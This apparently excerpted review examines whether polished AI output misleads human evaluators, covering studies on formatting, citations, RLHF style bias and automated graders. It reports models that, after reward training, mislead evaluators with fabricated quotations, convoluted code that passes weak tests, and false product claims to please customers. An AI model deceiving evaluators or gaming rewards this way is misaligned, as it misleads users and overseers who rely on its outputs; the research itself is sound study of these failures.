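The ideal test of formatting would show one wrong answer to some readers as a plain paragraph and to others with headings, bullet points and bold type. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) ran a looser version of this test. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six layouts, ranging from a direct answer to a plan followed by its execution, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the solutions.

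Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, took part. In the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without, and either picked the step that contained the error or said there was none. At the end of the study, participants chose their favorite layout.

| Layout | Chosen as favorite | Correct solutions flagged as wrong | Planted errors located |
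|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan layout was the most popular, but people located only 57% of the errors in it, compared with 96% in plain steps. A reader who sees a sensible plan may check whether the solution follows it rather than whether the solution is right. The plan may also add more text to search for the error.

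However, structure doesn't always seem to make errors harder to find. People located 90% of the errors when GPT-5 had split the problem into smaller ones. The more elaborate layouts also didn't make people more trusting. When asked how far they would rely on the reasoning to make a decision, participants rated plain steps highest on average (4.04 out of 5, against 3.88 for the plan). If good formatting worked mainly by making content more believable, the plan should have been rated higher.

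Participants were poor judges of which layout helped them. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best layout for critical evaluation (16 of 50) and for locating errors (13 of 50), but it produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates are less reliable than they look because each person saw each layout only once in this task, and only some of those solutions were correct. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would be two and five false alarms out of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in how well people located errors with plain steps and with the plan is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

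But the versions differed in more than layout. GPT-5 wrote each one from a different prompt, so the wording, length and level of detail also changed. Participants saw the same problem six times and could notice that one solution disagreed with the others, which a chatbot user normally can't do. The researchers also planted errors in questions about general facts only in the template layout and the series of smaller problems, so the results for those two layouts aren't fully comparable with the rest.

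In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) used the text that Google's AI search feature had produced for nine queries, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and kept the wording the same throughout. They showed it to 4,927 adults in the United States, who rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score on a seven-point scale.

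One group saw the text formatted as an ordinary Google search result, with a note that AI hadn't written it. Their trust was only 0.04 points higher than that of people who saw it presented as AI output, and this difference didn't hold up in one robustness check. Because the label changed along with the format, their effects could have partly cancelled out. Still, there is no sign here that a familiar, tidy format greatly affects belief when the words stay the same.

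### References

Numbered references or links make an answer look researched, and they also let a sceptical reader check the sources. A reference that doesn't support the answer only makes it look researched.

In Li and Aral's experiment, another group saw the AI text with clickable references. Adding the references raised trust by 0.09 points. The effect is small, but with so many participants it is unlikely to be chance. It was larger among people without a college degree.

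To test the effect of bad references, the researchers replaced one reference in copies of seven of the nine answers, using a broken link in five and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the references group saw three of the altered answers. Their trust in these was 0.02 points lower, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 0.05.

Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Their test supports only the narrower claim that replacing one reference with a bad one made little or no difference to trust. People who didn't click couldn't discover the problem, so the result may reflect how seldom they clicked more than how they judge sources.

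An answer the researchers left unaltered is more telling. For the query "government policy to fight inflation", Google's AI had included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are policies for fighting *deflation*. References significantly raised readers' trust in this partly wrong answer, even though one was an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". They did the same for only two of the other eight answers. This is still a single answer, and with nine separate comparisons, one or more could be significant by chance.

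Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested references unrelated to the answer. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and got replies of up to three sentences from GPT-4. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when the reader hovered over them. The addresses came from a web search for the text of the reply for some participants, and were drawn at random from earlier participants' questions for others.

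On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so most of the increase in trust seems to come from the first citation.

After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random. This implies that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. According to the paper's summary, even random citations increased trust, but the paper's only direct comparison of random citations with none covers answers whose citations people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55 when the citations were random, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and this difference could be due to chance.

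The 0.27-point drop is too large to be explained by readers noticing the bad sources. Random and relevant citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. For checking to lower the overall average by 0.27, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. The 7.55 average shows that it fell by less than one. People who had checked a random citation also didn't trust the answers to their next few questions any less.

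The drop more likely reflects differences between the 110 people who happened to get relevant citations and the 87 who got random ones. The researchers also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences more likely to look like real effects. The gain from having any citations has the same weakness, but it agrees with the small gain Li and Aral found in a much larger sample.

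Neither experiment suggests that references make people check less. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references spent more time on each answer and clicked more than those who didn't. The extra time came mostly in the first three answers and then faded, as if people had decided the links were sound. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over five numbers than one. Hovering over a citation also reveals only an address, so a reader who sees a respectable website still doesn't know whether the page supports the answer.

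People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Readers who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its sources.

Both experiments measured belief but did not ask participants to find errors. References could both raise trust and improve error detection if readers checked them, but a 10% checking rate suggests that for most readers they mainly raise trust.

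### Documents and code

In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which develops the chatbot Claude, looked at how people treat finished products. "Fluency" here means skill at using AI, not the smoothness of its prose. The index covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 11 behaviors that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal or questioning an answer.

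About 12.3% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5 points), provide examples (13.4 points) and refine the work over several rounds (9.7 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

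With 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. They also don't seem to come from a general lack of engagement. Users refined artifacts more often, and across the whole sample, users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely as others to question Claude's reasoning, so we would expect more questioning in artifact conversations.

One explanation Anthropic offers is that users treat work as finished if it looks finished. That would be an effect of polish, and the company advises users to pause when an output looks good and ask whether it is accurate. But the index didn't measure polish, and an artifact such as a rough script can be less polished than an ordinary chat reply. In effect, the index compared people who asked for an artifact with people who asked for an answer, and the two groups had different tasks.

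Anthropic itself notes that facts may matter less in some of those tasks. Someone designing a web page cares mainly about how it looks and whether it works, and the page may contain few facts to check, while someone asking whether a contract is enforceable cares about the reasoning.

Users may also point out missing context less often because their instructions were better. A user who explains her goal, gives examples and specifies a format has already supplied much of the context.

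Anthropic cannot see checks that users make outside the chat, such as running a program, opening a spreadsheet or sending a draft to a colleague, and artifacts are the kind of output people would check in these ways. A user who reports that a program crashes has checked it more thoroughly than someone who asks Claude to explain its reasoning. Yet the index might record her message only as a request to refine the work, and such requests were more common with artifacts. People may therefore have checked artifacts more than they checked ordinary answers.

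Running what an AI produced doesn't guarantee that users will find its mistakes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, many programmers checked the AI's code, but in ways that couldn't have exposed the silent defects. Similarly, a financial model can open without an error message and still contain the wrong tax rate.

Researchers could test the effect of a finished look by giving everyone the same task and the same flawed draft, shown to some people as plain text in the chat and to others as a formatted document in its own window. They would need to record the whole screen, so that opening a source or testing a formula counted as a check. If people in the document group checked less and missed more errors, the look would be the cause. Anthropic's data are a good reason to run this experiment, but they can't show what it would find.

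### "Workslop"

People who receive a finished document at work often didn't ask an AI for it and may not know that one wrote it. In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp, an online coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the term "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They define it as AI-generated work content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (Fortune, 2025). BetterUp's page *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* lists examples such as slick slides, lengthy reports and code without context.

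The definition of workslop includes work that lacks substance as well as work that contains errors, so a ten-page strategy memo that never recommends a strategy is workslop even if every sentence in it is true.

The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. It came most often from coworkers at their own level. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* reports that each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

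The best-known figures are the costs of workslop, $186 a month per worker and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These agree only if the $186 applies to workers who received workslop. At $186 a month for every employee, the annual total would be about $22 million. Counting only the 41% who received workslop (the more exact share that The Next Web gives) reduces it to about $9.2 million, or about $76 a month per person across the whole workforce.

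The survey's findings all rest on what people remembered and estimated. The researchers calculated the costs from respondents' own figures for their salaries and the time they lost, and an irritating document may seem to have taken longer than it did. Respondents also had to judge whether a colleague had used AI, and they could easily be wrong in either direction. People wrote empty memos and padded slides long before chatbots, so the survey alone can't show how much of the problem is new. BetterUp also has a commercial interest. Its summary of the survey describes workslop as a leadership problem and promotes the company's own platform as the solution.

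The survey is still useful evidence that readers often notice when a finished-looking document is poor. In a passage quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), the researchers expect their readers to have opened such a document, felt confused and then frustrated, and wondered whether the sender had thought it through. Their main complaint, quoted by Gizmodo, is that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", who then has too much to check and must interpret, correct or redo the work.

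But people can report only the workslop they noticed. If everyone accepted a polished report with a wrong figure, it would appear in the survey as good work or not at all. The 40% therefore reflects only work whose flaws recipients noticed, and it could rise because there are more bad documents or because readers have become better at spotting them. To find out how many errors recipients miss, a company would have to audit a random sample of its documents, including those nobody complained about.

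## Does training on human ratings reward polish over correctness?

Training on human ratings rewards the answers raters tend to choose, and they choose partly on style. In experiments with small models, this training led people to accept more wrong answers but hardly improved the models' accuracy. Polish was only part of the reason, because the models also learned to invent evidence and to write programs that were harder to read. Developers often use automated graders instead of people, and those graders have some of the same weaknesses.

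### How raters' choices become a model's habits

Raters often work fast. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowd workers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for overall quality. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that workers typically spent less than a minute and a half on each pair. In that time a worker can see that an answer is long, tidy and confident, but can rarely look up a fact.

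Developers then fit a reward model to the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. A version with a term for style looks like this:

P(A beats B) = σ(quality difference + γ × style difference)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and γ is the weight raters give to style. Suppose γ is 0.25 (an invented figure) and answers A and B are equal in quality, but A is one unit better in style. Raters would then prefer A with probability σ(0.25), or about 56%. To get half the votes, B would have to be 0.25 units better in quality, which is equivalent to about 43 Elo points.

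Training can magnify a 56–44 preference for the more polished answer. A reward model trained only on raters' choices will give each answer a score close to quality + 0.25 × style. If the language model writes several equally good answers and training favours the highest-scoring one, it will favour the most polished answer every time, not 56% of the time. Style may also be easier to improve than correctness, since a model can add headings to every answer but can't learn a missing fact from a rating. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model from its starting point, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

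A positive γ can reflect sensible choices, such as preferring the clearer of two correct answers. It becomes a problem when raters let good style make up for a wrong answer.

### Style in the votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, surprised many people by ranking near the top.

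In August of that year, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. This statistical adjustment separates the effect of length and formatting on votes from the effect of the model's quality. They added four style differences to the calculation: length in tokens and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. They divided each difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The calculation estimates a strength for every model and a coefficient, γ, for every style feature together.

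Length had a far larger γ than any of the formatting features. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B substantially. On a subset of harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and the Llama model rose to third.

In 2025 the site's operator, now called Arena, added emojis and emotional tone to the factors its ranking adjusts for. A Google model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to an Elo gap of 100 points.

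These figures don't prove that answers won because of their style. Longer answers may win because they contain useful working, in which case controlling for length removes credit for that working as well as for padding. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests that this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them, so the tone was part of the request. The calculation also leaves out some influences, such as refusals. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared the model's answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and noted GPT-4o mini's lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests, and votes lost through refusals have little to do with polish.

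Style control is still in use. When the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the published data, a maintainer updated the data by hand. But style control changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach it to favour length.

### Crowd workers and confident answers

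Preferring long answers does less damage if raters still mark down errors. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers score 900 texts for overall quality, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of fault. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This may understate how much raters dislike the errors they notice, because the people who marked the faults missed many of them.

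A second experiment showed more clearly how many they missed. The researchers told models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, or gave them no instruction about tone. They also checked 300 of the answers themselves, including some from models told to use simple or complex language. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction about tone | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
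|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the authoritative answers had the fewest errors and the cautious ones the most, but the researchers found the opposite. Using the workers' judgements to train a model for accuracy would have pushed it towards authoritative answers, which had the most errors.

The researchers' column is rough. It uses about 60 answers per instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% are probably about six and 14 answers, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the columns is harder to dismiss, though the workers' lack of time probably explains much of it. They received £0.60, less than three minutes' pay at £13 an hour, to check two answers for seven kinds of error each, and were asked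 to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers might simply sound more assertive. The question could also have raised the figure by asking how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, since good answers should be persuasive. Rewarding assertiveness would do less harm if models sounded assertive only when they had good reason to, but *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations were and how certain the model was internally.

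Training on human ratings may make models sound more assertive. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models. But Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, by a different method, and the two companies' models differ in many other ways. The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary. Settling the question requires comparing the same model before and after training on ratings.

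### Models that learned to mislead evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so they had to rely on the argument. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

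The researchers took small models that had learned to imitate good solutions and trained them further to earn a reward. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one that imitated careful human judgements of such arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests in a standard set, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

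| Task and source of reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

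The share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators approved more outputs because they accepted more of the wrong ones. The researchers calculated acceptance of wrong outputs only on questions the model got wrong both before and after the training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes in both reading conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

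After a model was trained on careful judgements, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its outputs, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Evaluators becoming more willing to accept any output can't easily explain this error rate unless a large majority of the outputs were wrong. The people who made the careful judgements had no time limit, so giving raters more time may not be enough to prevent the problem.

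Part of the change in the reading task was in polish. The earlier model's arguments often started in favour of one answer and drifted towards the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and better supported, though sometimes with invented evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The experiment doesn't separate the effect of consistent argument, which is a feature of good writing, from the effect of fabricated content.

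In the programming task, the code became *less* polished. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators couldn't follow the code, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test its evaluator wrote. An earlier version, also wrong, passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy for evaluators to spot. Training therefore favoured whatever evaluators would accept, which for code meant passing simple tests rather than being well presented.

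It's also debatable whether the programming result is about human ratings, since the reward was a pair of tests. Wen and colleagues defend the substitute by pointing out that it agreed with an evaluator's verdicts nearly as well as a second evaluator did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

They also trained models with a reward for correctness and had evaluators judge the outputs for 160 of the questions from the main experiment. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers. The models had only about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the effects may differ in size in much larger models.

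### A shopping assistant that promised too much

A rater who can't check an answer at all may reward good news. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. In one of the paper's tests, a model acts as a shop assistant. A customer wants a feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices, while the model may know whether the cheapest product has the feature. The researchers compared the model before and after RLHF that aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

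Before this training, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed otherwise, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. Afterwards, the figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. Over 80% of its answers got the top satisfaction rating, far more than before.

The model hadn't simply become confused. To measure this, the researchers compared *p*, the probability the model gave to a statement when they asked it a multiple-choice question, with *y*, whether it told the customer that the statement was true:

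Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index measures how little a model's claims depend on the probabilities it assigns to them. A model that always claims what it finds probable scores near 0, and so does one that systematically lies, because its claims still depend on those probabilities. A model that makes the same claims whatever the probabilities scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which means the model's claims depended less on information it still had.

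The researchers also counted "empty rhetoric", meaning fluent, flowery text with no substance. It became more common after training but did no measurable harm to customers' decisions. "Paltering", or misleading people with selected truths, did the most harm, and its estimated harm per answer nearly doubled. An assistant that praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risks is paltering, even if it uses plain language. The four kinds of misleading language in the study rose by 27% to 58% in the shop, but only by about 8% to 10% across a more varied set of 2,400 requests outside it.

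The shop is an extreme case because the customer can't check. But many real ratings are similar, because people who rate a chatbot's medical or legal answer straight away don't yet know how the advice will turn out.

### Attempts to reduce the reward for length and style

Length is the easiest part of polish to measure, and models have earned higher rewards by writing longer answers. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and others trained a language model using a reward model learned from users' upvotes on Stack Exchange. The language model produced long answers of lower quality.

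Researchers have since tried to remove length from the reward. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one kept unrelated to it, then uses only the second. Park and others separate length from quality in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. Both methods could backfire if longer answers are sometimes better, because they would also remove the reward for useful length. Neither corrects for a tone or layout that nobody thought to measure. Chatbot Arena's original adjustment similarly did not account for emojis.

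Another approach is to change what raters know when they judge. In an earlier paper, Liang and colleagues proposed a method called RLHS, which collects feedback after simulating what would happen if the user followed the advice. For example, a customer who has learned that her phone lacks 5G is unlikely to give the assistant the top rating. RLHS addresses the source of the problem more directly than counting tokens does, but it depends on the simulation predicting the consequences accurately.

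When a program can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly, as Wen's group did in their comparison. The check has to be thorough, since two simple tests were evidently not enough. No such check exists for an essay or a strategy memo. These published research methods don't establish how the makers of commercial chatbots train their models.

### Do automated graders share the fault?

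Developers use automated graders to compare models and to supply ratings for training, because the graders cost far less than people and don't tire. An automated grader could ignore style and check every claim. But developers usually test a grader by how well it agrees with people, so one that has learned to favor long, confident answers, as people do, would pass.

Liang and colleagues found that their grader matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time when checking for misleading language, although the raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The grader always matched the majority when at least 80% of raters agreed. These results are good evidence that the grader follows human opinion, but weaker evidence that the raters were right.

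Several studies have found that graders respond to things other than content. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, summarises two from 2023. Zheng and colleagues reported that graders tended to favour long answers, answers in a particular position and answers from the same model as the grader. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers could reverse the verdict. The swap isolates the effect of position because it changes neither answer, whereas length is harder to vary without adding information. A later version of AlpacaEval, a test that relies on an automated grader, adjusts for length in much the same way as Chatbot Arena.

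*Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between how much automated graders prefer a model and how well it does on more concrete tests. This suggests that training a model to score well with a grader may not make it better at anything else. The result doesn't show that the graders reward style, since they might be rewarding some other quality that those tests miss.

### Tidy tool results with facts missing

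Graders increasingly judge the work of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines. A piece of code called a formatter turns each tool's result into text for the model. Jeffries studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive. Its formatters left out important facts. The result of a search for documents from 1920 began "Found 20 document(s)", though the archive held 4,772 and the tool could return only 20 at a time. Another tool's output described a search of "the FULL text", but the tool had stopped after a million characters.

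He wrote two versions of the text for each of 40 tool results, one misleading and one complete, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model answered a question from each version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. He also wrote one false answer for each result and had the three models act as verifiers, deciding whether the tool's text supported it, which gave 240 verdicts. The figures for agents in the table cover 32 of the 40 results, because he had used the other eight to refine the grading.

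| What the misleading text left out or obscured | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim (misleading, complete text) | False answers that verifiers accepted (misleading, complete text) |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a document the tool had searched | 100%, 8% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| How many results existed | 62%, 0% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100%, 20% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
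| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100%, 94% | 18 of 30, 14 of 30 |

The drop from 90 acceptances out of 90 to none isn't purely an effect of style, because the complete text also added facts and sometimes instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent. A verifier that reads only "Found 20 document(s)" cannot tell what is missing.

In a further test, Jeffries had two verifiers judge each of 46 false answers that agents had written. When the verifiers saw only the misleading text, they accepted 96% of the answers as supported and, when asked about correctness instead, 98% as correct. When they were also given the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. So these graders could recognise the errors, at least in the selected cases, but asking them to check an answer against a tidy piece of text didn't lead them to doubt the text.

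The ID numbers are an exception. The complete text labelled each document number with a short tag, "doc", yet agents who needed the number of a scanned page still presented document numbers as scan numbers. Only seven of 120 answers correctly said that the scan number wasn't there. The other repairs were mostly explicit statements, such as "this page is not exhaustive", so a short label may be too easy to overlook. The question was also harder, because the right response was to say that the tool's text contained no answer. Jeffries concludes that better wording won't solve this problem and that the software should reject the wrong kind of number.

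## Is polish the cause, or something else about AI answers?

People often follow wrong AI advice for reasons that have little to do with how well it is written. In recent experiments, many people adopted wrong answers that came with only a sentence or two of explanation, and some gave up a correct answer after reading a verdict with no reasons. Polish may add to this, because a conversation changed more minds than a verdict alone, but the conversation also contained arguments, which could also explain the difference. Readers can also distrust a text because AI wrote it, though they seem to distrust true and false claims alike.

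### Other reasons to accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation because a machine made it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in people using automated aids such as cockpit warning systems, which produce hardly any prose. Someone who has gotten hundreds of correct answers from a chatbot may trust the next one regardless of how it is written.

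Readers may also accept an answer because they agree with its conclusion. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements, people who agreed with the AI's verdict trusted the system more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (−0.29). The influence could run both ways, because some participants may have disagreed with the verdict after spotting an error.

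Other errors are believable even when badly written. If a chatbot gets a minor film character's pet wrong, a reader who hasn't seen the film has no reason to doubt it, and checking may take more time than the answer is worth.

| Explanation | If the same wrong answer is badly written | What would reduce acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | Fewer people accept it | Rougher presentation |
| Automation bias | Little change | Seeing the AI make mistakes |
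| Agreement with the conclusion | Little change | A conclusion the reader dislikes |
| Plausible content | Little change | An error the reader finds far-fetched |
| Cost of checking | Little change, if checking takes as long | A quicker check, or more at stake |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one can look like another. For example, a badly written answer might make people suspect that the machine has malfunctioned. They would then accept fewer wrong answers, as the polish explanation predicts, but the reason would be that they had lost trust in the machine.

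### Wrong answers about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small details in films, such as what pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams* (a cat). Participants could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all these questions wrong. In four of the five experiments, the researchers had saved three of the model's answers to each question and showed participants one of them. For example, one saved answer was that Asenath had a capuchin monkey.

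The three experiments had 2,508 participants in total, some of whom earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table gives simple averages of the three experiments.

| | Correct | "I don't know" or no real answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27.5% | 27.8% |
| AI, no money at stake | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| No AI, money at stake | 29.1% | 33.7% |
| AI, money at stake | 15.9% | 5.6% |

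With no money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from about 45% to 89%. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, but some came from people who would have been right. The AI's advice had much the same effect in the experiment where it appeared automatically as in those where people had to request it. In the one experiment where researchers measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

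These people were mostly copying the stored answers. One of the 18, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied all 18 would have scored about 6%.

The stored answers were one or two plain sentences, so headings, length and elaborate argument can't explain the effect. But all were grammatical, and most were worded confidently. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They didn't test this, and they list trust in AI as another possible cause.

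They also argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants received no feedback, so they couldn't have known that. Newer models got several of the same questions right, and someone used to good answers from chatbots could reasonably have expected them here. Participants' reliance on the advice fits automation bias at least as well as it fits an effect of polish.

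The payments also suggest that people's mistake was being too sure. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. People with AI advice and money at stake were 74% sure on average, so answering was consistent with what they believed. But even these small stakes led people to ask for advice less often and get more answers right, so some of the copying came from a lack of effort.

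Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to defer to the AI completely. The comparison is hard to make because a person can move partway towards someone's estimate of a date, but not towards an answer like "monkey". None of the experiments included a human adviser giving the same wrong answers.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

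Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

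In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it gave the right answer and 31.5% when it gave the wrong one. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

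People consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they did, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it as wrong, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.62 and their response bias (c) about 1.14. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions had about the same sensitivity but a c of only 0.33, so the puzzle-solvers were far more reluctant to object, though the tasks are very different.

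The plausibility of the wrong answers explains part of this. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people would have thought of anyway, so giving that answer doesn't always mean surrendering to the chatbot. The 14-point fall in accuracy therefore measures the harm better than the share of wrong answers that people followed, which was 80%. The results also can't show that people stopped thinking, since someone can think about the bat-and-ball problem and still answer 10 cents.

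The effort of checking explains less. Anyone could test the 10-cent answer in seconds by adding up the two prices. In a second experiment, people with a 30-second limit followed 72% of the wrong answers they received, and people with no limit followed 75%. A third experiment added payments and feedback on each puzzle, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as automation bias predicts. They expect fluency and format to matter too, but didn't vary either one.

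### A bare verdict and a conversation

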